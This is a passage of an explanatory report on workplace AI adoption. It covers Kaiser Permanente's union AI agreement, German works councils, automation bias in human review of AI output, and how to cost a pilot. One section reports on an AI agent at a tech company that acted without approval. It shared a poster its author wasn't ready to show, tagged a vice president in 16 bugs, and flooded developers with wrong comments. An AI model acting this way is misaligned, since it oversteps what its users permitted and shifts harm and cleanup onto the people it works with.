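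Job security took up little time, probably because the older agreement already covered it. The hardest argument was over when workers' involvement should begin. Union representatives wanted it to start "at inception", meaning when somebody decides what the problem is and whether a particular tool might solve it. Several said existing agreements already required this. Managers accepted that early involvement could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for implementation. By then, Kaiser would normally have chosen the product.

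The managers had practical reasons. Kaiser's regions and departments buy much of their technology separately, and even some of the managers in the talks didn't know who made which decisions. One of them pointed out that ideas and pilots start all over the organisation, so if the contract promised involvement at inception, Kaiser would often break the promise without meaning to and workers would file grievances. He was probably right, but a vaguer promise is easier to keep partly because it commits Kaiser to less.

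The unions also asked repeatedly for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Without an inventory, both sides would probably struggle to tell which systems workers should have heard about.

Managers and unions also disagreed about who could overrule an AI recommendation. Managers noted that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their own decisions. The unions also represent many people without licences, and wanted their judgement protected too. The negotiators eventually wrote that AI should complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", adding "professional practice" to cover employees without licences. The text also mentions a human "ability to intervene, as appropriate", but does not specify who decides when intervention is appropriate.

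The group considered four simpler arrangements and rejected all of them:

- **Keeping the existing processes.** Managers preferred this at first, but the group accepted that these processes didn't reliably bring up workers' concerns early.
- **Giving unions seats on technology committees.** Managers objected that the committees discuss confidential and financial matters and need specialist knowledge. Both sides doubted that seats alone would involve workers early enough.
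- **Using a joint task force that already looked for savings.** Its agenda was too full. Kochan and colleagues had a further worry, which they didn't hear anyone raise, that treating AI as a way to cut costs would favour tools that replace people.
- **Relying on regional partnership councils to connect local ideas with national plans.** The councils were overloaded, and they worked differently from one region to another.

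### What the agreement does and doesn't do

The negotiators agreed to create a national task force and give the unit-based teams a larger role. The task force has ten members, five from each side, and is meant to include senior union leaders and executives with experience in technology. It discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, identifies training needs and helps plan communication with staff. The unit-based teams are to receive training in innovation and propose uses of AI from their own work. Kaiser is to improve the database that tracks the teams' projects, so that a clinic in Oregon can see what one in Georgia has already tried.

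The full text of *AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, gives workers much less power than a summary might suggest.

The task force makes recommendations but can't approve, refuse or delay a system. The equal division of seats therefore gives the unions an equal part in the discussion but no veto over the result. Of the four degrees, Kaiser has promised consultation, through a jointly run body. It has also promised a way for workers to start projects.

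The agreement also doesn't guarantee the early involvement that the unions had argued for. The two sides agree to incorporate employees' input into the life of a technology, but say only that this "may include but is not limited to" identifying the problem and designing the solution.

The agreement commits both sides to avoiding discrimination and to being transparent and accountable, but it sets no specific limits that a worker could enforce. Kaiser must tell the union, "per local practice", about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. Any resulting dispute goes through the local contract's procedures rather than the national ones, so nurses in different regions may have different remedies for the same complaint.

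The negotiators also never agreed on a body to carry ideas between the 3,500 local teams and the ten-person task force, and left the task force to work it out. Regional councils were supposed to assign some duties by 1 April 2026, such as reviewing and reporting the teams' projects. Kochan and colleagues regard the lack of a connecting body as a serious gap, because research on other suggestion schemes indicates that people stop contributing when nobody in the middle processes their ideas.

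Finally, few of the managers in the talks decide which technology Kaiser buys, and some union members wondered who did. The task force could easily have the same problem if Kaiser sends mainly labour relations staff.

Other unions have bargained for fixed protections instead. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* describes three unions that won AI-related job protections covering about 30,000 people in total across Italy, Ireland and the United States. A fixed rule is easier to enforce than a right to discuss, but it covers only the uses of AI that negotiators thought of when they wrote it, so a union would ideally have both.

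### Strikes and the end of national bargaining

The two sides approved the AI agreement on 22 August 2025 but then disagreed over pay. Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October. According to the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, Kaiser "paused" national bargaining on 15 December. On 21 January, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Know the facts about the shift to local bargaining* (2026), the company told employees that it would negotiate all open issues locally while honouring what the national negotiators had already agreed.

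Five days later, about 31,000 nurses and other staff in California and Hawaii walked out, as Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reports. They stayed out until 23 February. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5% pay rise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October.

The AI agreement remained in place through all this, and both sides attached it to each local contract. In *Alliance union agreements ratified*, Kaiser executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) announced on 16 April that union members had ratified 52 contracts. Kochan and colleagues see this arrangement as a chance for local experiments. It also makes a national task force dependent on dozens of separate contracts with an employer that has just given up national bargaining.

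Kaiser and the unions promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August 2026. In July, Kochan and colleagues still described its launch as a next step, and it is unclear whether it has met since. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, an article from 28 September, describes a small, senior task force that sets AI strategy for the whole company, but the agreement doesn't give the task force that power. The article also reports that Kaiser is upgrading its project tracker.

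The partnership's future is also uncertain. The two sides signed a memorandum promising talks on how to "reconstitute" it. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned version of the memorandum for three unions in Oregon and Hawaii, requires these talks to begin within 90 days of ratification and finish by 31 December 2026, unless both sides extend them. In early December it was unclear how far the talks had got.

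These talks matter for AI because the same draft moves the unit-based teams, through which workers start projects, into a new document whose initial term also ends on 31 December. The teams wouldn't automatically end then, because without a new deal the document would last as long as the underlying partnership agreement. But the draft classes the teams as a "permissive" subject, which under American law means that neither side has to bargain over them. They therefore depend heavily on Kaiser continuing to want them.

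Some Kaiser employees outside the Alliance have been more confrontational. KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI* describes a one-day strike that other unions called in March over AI in mental health care. Kaiser replied that the unions were misrepresenting its plans and that many AI tools could give clinicians more time for patients. In July, The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reported that call-centre nurses believed AI and surveillance tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Even if the AI agreement covered these nurses, it would give them little more than notice of new monitoring and access to their local grievance procedure.

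### What gives German works councils influence

German works councils have a stronger position because employers need their consent to use software that can monitor employees. The CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, calls this "a veto, not just a voice" in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026).

Deutsche Telekom shows how a council can use that power. Since 2016, management and the group works council have signed several agreements on digital technology. They have also developed a manifesto that structures decisions about new AI systems, a digital roadmap, and a more flexible kind of agreement for software that keeps changing. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* cites strong bargaining rights and strict German limits on collecting data about workers as sources of the council's strength.

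A manifesto wouldn't achieve much by itself. Telekom's managers have a good reason to take theirs seriously because they know the council can often hold up a system by withholding its signature. Kaiser's agreement opens with similar sentiments, but the American unions don't have that power.

Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University has long studied such negotiations. Her most recent study, published with Tobias Kämpf and Barbara Langes in January 2026, compared three German technology companies. An earlier article by Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one German and one Norwegian. Worker representatives at both used their existing institutions to protect employees' privacy and discretion from remote monitoring and scheduling software. Their power came from different sources, including rights to joint decisions, the enforcement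 of data protection law and established structures for cooperation with management. Workers may be able to influence decisions without a German works council, but it seems to help if they have some power that managers can't withdraw.

*Global Case Studies of Social Dialogue on AI and Algorithmic Management* (2025), written by Doellgast and four co-authors for the International Labour Organization, examines negotiations over AI in several countries. It finds that talks are more effective where employers face limits on "exit", workers have support for a collective voice, and unions include people in weaker positions. Without limits on exit, for example, an insurer could agree to everything its works council asks for and then send its claims work to a contractor abroad, so that the agreement covers very few people.

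A works council can veto only monitoring, so it can win better shift planning, health protection and sick pay and still have no say over the algorithm that organises the work. It can trade its consent for changes to the job only if the employer wants the software badly enough.

Evidence on the results of involving workers is limited. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports a study based on interviews with managers and works council chairs in over 230 cases. Management had actively involved the council from the outset in about 53% of them, and stressful intensification of work was significantly less common in those cases. Early involvement may not be the cause, since companies that treat their staff well may also consult them early. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes worker voice as a largely unstudied influence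 on whether firms use AI to support workers or replace them.

### Objections about speed, confidentiality and expertise

Kaiser's managers raised speed more often and more directly than any other concern. They said that AI changes quickly, competitors are buying it, and union representatives have busy jobs. The unions replied that delays come from involving workers too late. They described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before workers could comment, and others where it had asked for comments and then ignored them. Managers accepted that moving too fast could lead to expensive rework.

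The unions' examples show that leaving workers out can be slow, but not that including them is usually faster. In Germany, reaching agreement with a works council can take several months. Employers can shorten this considerably by following the CHRO Association's advice to negotiate over categories of AI use instead of named products, because products get replaced. The insurer could agree once with its handlers that AI may search files and draft letters, and keep the longer discussions for tools that evaluate people or help decide claims.

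Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who sees a supplier's prices or plans for an unannounced merger. It is a much weaker reason to exclude workers from defining the problem, since they can discuss why claims take nine days without seeing confidential information. At Kaiser, concerns about confidentiality helped keep the unions off the technology committees, leaving them with a separate body further from purchasing decisions. An employer could instead share sensitive documents with a few representatives who promise to keep them secret. German works council members already have a legal duty to protect business secrets. The promise should cover only specific facts for a limited time, because representatives need to discuss the project with their colleagues to represent them well.

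Managers with experience of buying technology argued that specialists should have the main say in choosing products and negotiating with suppliers. Frontline workers answered that they knew how a tool would affect patients and whether it was practical to use. Both claims are reasonable because they concern different questions. An IT specialist can judge whether a system stores patient records securely, while a nurse can judge whether anybody could use it with a frightened patient holding her arm. The managers seem to have found the frontline workers' stories useful. Few of them worked close to clinical operations, and they listened with great interest and sometimes surprise.

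Representatives need some technical knowledge to question a confident supplier's claims. The CHRO Association recommends preparing a technical briefing before negotiations begin. Kochan and colleagues suggest that union members of the task force should have deep expertise in AI or acquire it through training.

Some managers also thought, though they mostly said so in private, that the existing joint committees achieved little, and they didn't want another one. Several union representatives suspected that managers felt this way and were frustrated that nobody would say so openly. The unspoken disagreement slowed the talks. It might have been more productive to ask which committees had ever changed a decision and to close the others.

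### What an employer without a union can do

TechEquity's *Take the mic* (2025) describes unions as the most effective way for workers to influence technology, but it explores alternatives because most American workers don't belong to one. Kochan and colleagues believe that other employers could adapt Kaiser's methods. They leave open whether workers' input would have any influence without collective representation.

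If the insurer has no union and wants its handlers to have real influence, four commitments would help, though the case for them is based more on reasoning than on trials.

An employer could start by giving worker representatives paid time for the work. Two representatives might each get four hours a week while the redesign lasts, with their caseloads reduced to match. If their caseloads stay the same, they will have to read the supplier's documents at home, or their colleagues will have to do their claims and will resent it.

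The handlers should elect their representatives by secret ballot, because managers tend to pick people who are articulate and enthusiastic about technology, and these are often the people with the least to lose. The insurer should also promise in writing not to punish representatives for what they say, and let someone outside the claims department investigate any complaint of retaliation.

*Published answers* make it harder for managers to collect suggestions and then ignore them. The insurer could list every question and proposal where the whole team can see it. Within ten working days, a manager with the authority to decide would accept, amend or refuse each one and give a reason. A refusal such as "we can't give everyone the first phone call because it would require two extra posts" at least gives the handlers a reason they can challenge.

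The strongest commitment is a *power to pause*. If the representatives believe a system is harming claimants or handlers, they can stop it for five working days while somebody investigates. Only a director outside the project can restart it sooner, and must explain why in writing. If managers fear that representatives will use the power constantly, the insurer could limit it to two pauses a quarter at first and see whether the pauses uncover real problems.

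The employer provides all of this voluntarily, and a new chief executive could withdraw it. The insurer can make this harder by promising six months' notice before it changes the arrangement. Even then, representatives who rely on the goodwill of the people they are questioning will sometimes hold back.

American employers need legal advice before they copy this scheme, because giving a staff committee paid time could count as illegal support. The National Labor Relations Board may treat a committee as a labour organisation if it makes proposals about working conditions for management to accept or reject. In 2001 the Board allowed committees with real decision-making authority at an aluminium can factory. An American employer may therefore face less legal risk if it lets workers decide certain matters than if it asks a committee for recommendations.

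Letting workers start projects is easier to arrange without a union. The insurer could give each team a small budget, safe tools and a clear rule about which customer data they may use. Kochan and colleagues suggest two kinds of helper for Kaiser's teams, and both would suit other employers. IT staff could listen to frontline workers' problems and look for technology that fits. Trained colleagues could serve as peer advisers, as they did when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Employees trusted those advisers, and peer advisers are also likely to hear about problems that workers wouldn't tell a manager.

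### Whether collecting opinions amounts to influence

Some employers now use AI to ask staff for their views. A chatbot can interview thousands of people every week, ask follow-up questions and sort the answers, which no human resources department could afford to do by hand. It is less clear whether employees would feel heard or whether anything would change.

*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, February 2026) proposes a randomised experiment among about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm, but has no results. The experiment would randomly assign consultants to one of three groups for three to six months. One group would have no structured way to give its views, another would have surveys and a human coach, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent.

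Tamme and Levin argue that listening to employees normally gives managers information they can use to improve the work and also shows employees that they are respected. AI could collect and pass on more suggestions than a human coach while making people feel less valued, perhaps because they find it impersonal or suspect surveillance. The experiment would therefore measure well-being separately from the number of suggestions people make and the number the firm carries out. Both the suggestions and well-being could then affect the consultants' performance ratings.

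The existing surveys could be much better. About 60% of consultants responded in 2025, and in a sample month only about 19% of surveys included a written comment.

The researchers would link survey data to individual ratings through a permanent identifier, to connect what consultants experience with how well they perform. This makes sense for the analysis but could discourage honesty. A consultant who knows about the link may hesitate to tell an AI agent that her project leader is incompetent. An employer that copied the method would need to keep the conversations away from anyone who evaluates staff, and convince employees that it had done so.

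The planned count of implemented suggestions comes closer to measuring workers' influence than measures of participation or satisfaction do. But a firm could implement hundreds of suggestions about meetings and templates while refusing to discuss whether AI should replace its junior analysts. The main outcome is the consultants' performance, and if the AI agent improved it, the firm would have a useful management tool, but the consultants might have no more control over their work.

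An employer that consults workers but can ignore every answer gives them no power over the decision. Being heard can still be valuable even when nothing changes, and the employer may have good reasons to refuse a request. The Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* argues that workers need a voice with enough power behind it to prevent employers from dominating them. One can agree with this without accepting the institute's further view that workers themselves should decide how employers use AI.

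The insurer can keep the target state it drafted before consulting anyone and compare it with the version it approves, to check whether the consultation influenced the decision. Suppose the handlers submitted forty comments, and the directors received an AI summary saying that staff "value human contact". If the approved version only adds a sentence about the importance of human contact, the handlers have supplied information but have not influenced the decision. Restoring the first phone call, or hiring another loss adjuster and postponing the software, would show that they had.

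## Making human review of AI output effective

The claims handlers may have a say in the system's design and still lose control once it is running. In the insurer's workflow record, AI proposes whether a policy covers a claim and a handler confirms it. Suppose a handler's screen shows "Not covered, clause 4.2" above a large green button to confirm. The claimant's message is in another system, ninety more claims are waiting, and to disagree she would have to write a paragraph that her team leader will read, so she presses the button. The decision is now recorded as a human one, but the outcome would have been the same without her review.

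*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. Its framework, developed by 20 researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields, separates monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) from intervening (doing something about it). The handler in this example can't do either very well.

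### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs competence, time, information and authority, and having three of them doesn't make up for lacking the fourth.

*Competence* means knowing household insurance well enough to judge the answer, and knowing the mistakes this AI tends to make. A trainee who lacks this knowledge can check only whether the answer reads well, which is a weak check because AI answers nearly always read well.

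Without enough *time*, the handler reads the conclusion and skips the policy. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. But people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, so giving one person an unhurried day of checking isn't a good solution.

*Information* means evidence that the handler can compare with the AI's answer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) tested how well AI auditors found hidden flaws in AI-produced research. They were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the finished paper, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% when they also saw the working files. Human reviewers may differ, but a handler who sees only "not covered" has a similar problem. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,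 reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The handler would probably gain more from seeing the clause, the claimant's message and the photographs on one screen.

If a reviewer has no *authority* to overturn a refusal, she can only report that it is wrong, and the letter may go out before her report reaches anyone.

### Automation bias

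Even reviewers who have all four are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. A handler may approve a wrong refusal because the AI recommended it. She may also miss a suspicious invoice because the AI didn't flag it, and this kind of error is harder to study.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on only about half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. On average, AI brought the estimates closer to the truth. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who was right alone switched to a wrong answer after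 wrong advice, while 29 assessments went from wrong to right. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The study had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway.

Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group put the right diagnosis first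 in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three flawed cases, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. ChatGPT has improved since then, but better models still sometimes give wrong advice, and the trial tested how physicians respond to it.

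Reviewers may be no better at stopping discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that they often put their company's interests before fairness and needed clearer guidelines on when to override the AI.

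Other evidence, however, suggests that human review can improve AI output. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026), recruiters who reviewed AI recommendations produced shortlists that were fairer by gender than the recommendations alone. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions were harder to spot than mistakes.

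The setting probably explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, where experts did realistic versions of their own work. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing faster. This is a good reason to expect less automation bias from experienced claims handlers, but a handler who has to clear ninety claims by lunchtime has much the same incentive to rush as the online workers.

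Reviewers also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants in both samples rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which they did in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Employers therefore can't judge reviewers only by how often they disagree with the AI.

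### Answering for decisions one can't change

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used every day. Six were physicians, five worked in banks, and five had other jobs, from crew member at a multinational chain to recruiting director. Lee and colleagues found that some workers remained accountable for decisions after the authority to make them had moved to AI.

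This problem was clearest for the bank staff, who had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers' experience suggested that the software had missed something important, but the software gave them few ways to add the missing facts.

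A system that only recommends can end up in much the same position. The recruiting director said that his team usually went along with the AI, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". To find out who decides in practice, an employer could check which choices workers have to justify. If they have to write an explanation only when they disagree with the AI, the AI has most of the authority, even if the procedure calls it advisory.

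What workers need also depends on what the AI does. Here are the three roles that Lee and colleagues identified, applied to the insurer:

| | AI assists | AI decides and the worker explains | AI directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AI suggests which clause applies | AI refuses a claim and a handler phones the claimant | AI assigns each day's claims |
| Useful explanation | Where this answer may be unreliable, and what else the AI considered | Reasons and next steps that make sense to the claimant | The rules for assigning claims, and who gets which kind over several weeks |
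| Useful control | Freedom to reject the suggestion | A way to add facts and reopen the case | A way for the team to challenge the rules |

A confidence score might help the handler in the first column, but it would be almost useless during a phone call with somebody who has no ceiling. What helps also depends on the worker's experience. The experts in the study wanted brief warnings, while less experienced workers needed fuller reasoning that they could learn from.

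The study is small, and each role came from a different sector, so some of the differences may reflect the sector, such as medicine or banking, more than the kind of AI. The mismatch is still easy to recognise. If the insurer ever lets AI refuse small claims, it should either give handlers the power to reopen them or put a more senior person's name and phone number on the refusal letter.

### An AI agent as a colleague

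Review gets harder when an agent works among a group of people instead of sending its output to one of them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, September 2026) examined such an agent at a large technology company. Over five months, more than 20 teams gave "Team Agent" access to their chats, documents and code. It could schedule meetings, file software bugs, summarise discussions and comment on people's tone, with or without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

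One person called the agent a "lifesaver". It also found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which a technical lead then approved. But it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs and shared a link to a poster that its author wasn't ready to show anyone. In another team, it mistook differences between document versions for contradictions and left so many comments that developers lost working time the next morning.

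Nobody had to approve these actions first, so colleagues ended up reviewing them afterwards, though nobody had given them the job or the time. The agent also weakened the checks people normally provide for each other. When it replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem, and the person who had asked got no help. Several people felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations to private chats without the agent.

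Every team member had signed a consent agreement, but one felt the agent had been "thrust upon us", and another didn't remember anyone agreeing to its private messages.

Participants wanted the agent to start with small tasks and earn more freedom by doing them well, as a new employee would. One suggested a code of conduct for agents. Qadri and colleagues recommend that agents have their own permissions, that software mark what agents have done and make it easy to undo, and that companies state who is responsible for an agent's actions. They also want teams to consent to an agent before it is introduced. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers at a company keen on AI, and workers in other jobs, such as claims handlers, might well be less patient with an agent. Some of the paper's authors built the agent, although they saw only final insights and anonymised quotes.

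### Safeguards and their costs

Handlers already record their own judgement before seeing the AI's on larger damage estimates, and the insurer could extend this to refusals and a random selection of other decisions. An independent record would at least show when the AI had changed a handler's mind, which is a real possibility given that the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. However, handlers save almost no time on claims reviewed this way.

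Planted test errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes. The insurer puts known wrong answers into the queue, counts how many the team finds, and removes the rest before they reach a claimant. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert after a long run of good answers. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were correct.

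Somebody has to invent realistic errors for the tests, and handlers will resent the tests if managers use them to single out individuals. The insurer should announce the tests beforehand and report only team results. It also needs enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If the team catches 12 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

A *cap on cases per hour* protects the time for each check. If each check takes two minutes, a handler could review 30 outputs an hour without pausing, so 20 is a more sensible limit. With that limit, the insurer will need more reviewers, or claimants will wait longer.

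A *no-penalty override* means that reviewers' targets and appraisals do not suffer when they disagree with the AI in good faith. Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A handler could choose a reason from a short list and add details later. Some overrides will be mistaken, so a colleague should check a sample of them, along with a sample of approvals.

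Each agent's named owner needs a few hours a week to oversee it and the power to suspend it. Naming two people can be worse than naming one, because each might leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

The *fallback for outages* in the workflow record has to be realistic. If the team can process only 60 claims a day by hand, somebody should decide beforehand which 60 come first. Handlers also need to see what the AI had already done on each claim when it stopped. They need occasional practice without AI, because people lose skills they don't use, and that practice takes time away from the queue.

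Finally, the insurer must choose between *sampling and full review*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves every decision, from one "on the loop", who handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who reviews overall results. Checking more of the work costs more, and a rough calculation shows how much benefit the extra checking brings.

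### What 200 checks a day achieve

Suppose the AI produces 200 outputs a day and six of them (3%) are wrong. At two minutes per check, reviewing every output takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they miss an average of 2.4 a day, or 600 over 250 working days.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of how the time spent on each check affects the share of errors found. It assumes that a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors in each further minute. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in two minutes, they find 60% of the rest in the next two, for a total of 84%.

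| Review | Time per day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Random 10%, two minutes each | 40 min | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Everything, one minute each | 3 h 20 min | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Everything, two minutes each | 6 h 40 min | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Everything, four minutes each | 13 h 20 min | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Random sampling stops very few errors. It is meant to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and the insurer has to correct that estimate for the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they will report an error rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 3%.

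Concentrating on risky cases can work much better. Suppose four of the six daily errors occur among 60 claims of a recognisable kind, such as those with more than one cause of damage. If handlers spend four minutes on each of these 60 and skip the rest, they catch about 3.4 errors in four hours, nearly as many as if they spent two minutes on every claim. They should still sample the other 140, in case errors become more common there.

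With two-minute reviews, reviewers spend 111 minutes checking for each error they catch. If a typical missed error takes only half an hour to fix later, full review takes more time than it saves. But this comparison counts only the insurer's time, so it is a poor guide to whether refusals need full review.

A more accurate AI won't necessarily mean fewer missed errors. In Lijo's model, sensible reviewers respond to greater accuracy by checking less, so the work gets faster but about as many errors get through as before. This changes only once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. In his example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, this happens at an error rate of about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI has reached that rate, a company would need to check 352 outputs in a row and find no errors, assuming reviewers catch them all. If reviewers catch 60%, the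 same result would show only that the error rate was below about 1.4%.

### Signs that review has stopped working

An approval rate near 100% is the best-known warning sign, but the insurer has to compare it with the AI's error rate. In the example above, perfect reviewers would approve 97% of outputs, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would approve 98.2%, assuming they reject no correct outputs. If the team approves 99.9%, it rejects one output every five days, and the AI makes about 30 errors in that time.

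A low rate of use can also mislead. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. This doesn't prove that they checked the drafts carefully, because the system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered.

Faster reviewing can lead to a net loss of time. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. The insurer should be suspicious if checking times fall without any improvement in the AI or the screen.

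Other signs are easier to see from inside the team. Handlers may approve long documents within seconds, or be unable to say why they approved a claim that morning. The two most confident people may be the only ones who ever override anything. Claimants' appeals may reveal errors that review should have caught. A handler who stops a payment may get a call from her manager and not stop another.

If the team keeps missing planted errors after the insurer has fixed the screen, the workload and the penalties, the insurer should stop counting the review as a safeguard. Keeping the approval button would mainly ensure that there was a handler to blame. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) also advised against relying on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The insurer could instead give the task back to people, or limit the AI to cases where a mistake would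 do little harm and be easy to undo.

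## Running a pilot and counting all the costs

If the insurer's handlers need five minutes to check each AI answer properly, the new workflow may still save time, but if they need ten it may save none. To find out how long checking takes, the insurer needs a *pilot*, a limited trial of the new workflow on real claims, before it commits the whole team. The pilot is useful as evidence only if its result could still change the insurer's decision.

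### Calculating the net value

The *net value* of a redesign is the time it saves minus the work it creates. That work includes checking the AI's output, handling exceptions the AI can't, fixing mistakes, and effort that shifts to people outside the team.

The figures in this example are invented. Before the redesign, a handler spends 20 minutes on a case, and 2% of cases later need a 45-minute repair, such as reopening a claim after somebody paid the wrong amount. AI cuts handling time to 8 minutes but adds other work.

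| Average minutes per case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the case | 20 | 8 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 5 |
| Exceptions (10% of cases, 15 minutes each) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repairs (2% of cases before, 4% after, 45 minutes each) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **20.9** | **16.3** |

A supplier would probably advertise the drop from 20 minutes to 8, a saving of 60%. In the full count, the saving is 4.6 minutes, or 22%. This gain disappears if checking takes 9.6 minutes instead of 5. It would also disappear if exceptions reached about 41% of cases, or if repairs reached about 14%. The insurer should therefore measure checking time especially carefully. The supplier is unlikely to know it, because it depends on the insurer's own staff, screens and claims.

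The table still omits time spent by other departments. Suppose one claimant in twenty now rings the complaints team about a confusing letter, and each call takes half an hour. That adds 1.5 minutes per case, which the claims team's records don't include, and reduces the saving to 3.1 minutes, or 15%.

At 1,000 cases a week, the insurer would save 200 hours a week by the supplier's figure, but about 52 by the full count. If the software costs £1,200 a week and staff time costs £30 an hour, the software costs as much as 40 hours of staff time. That leaves a saving of about 12 hours a week, so the insurer would need about a year to recover 600 hours of mapping, training and meetings.

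Counting only minutes can make a worse service look better. If the insurer cuts checking to two minutes and repairs rise from 4% to 8%, the total in the table falls to 15.1 minutes. The saving grows from 22% to 28%, although 40 more claims go wrong every week. The insurer therefore needs a separate limit on errors. It also needs to look for wrongly refused claims, since those that nobody appeals are never counted as repairs.

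Handlers used to spend about 4% of their time on repairs, but they now spend half of it on checking, exceptions and repairs. A handler could reasonably consider the job worse, even though each case takes less time.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Before anything changes, the insurer records a *baseline* of how the work goes. For four weeks it measures handling time, repairs, complaints and waiting times, and the handlers answer a short survey about their jobs. Without a baseline, people have to remember how long things used to take, and they aren't good at it.

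A baseline isn't enough, because other things change during a pilot. Fewer pipes burst in spring, and new handlers get faster with practice. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave some customer-service agents an AI assistant. Those agents' chats became about 5% shorter on average than in the month before, but the improvement was only 1.1% when measured against agents without the assistant. The two calculations average the chats slightly differently, but a manager who looked only at before and after would have greatly overestimated the AI's effect.

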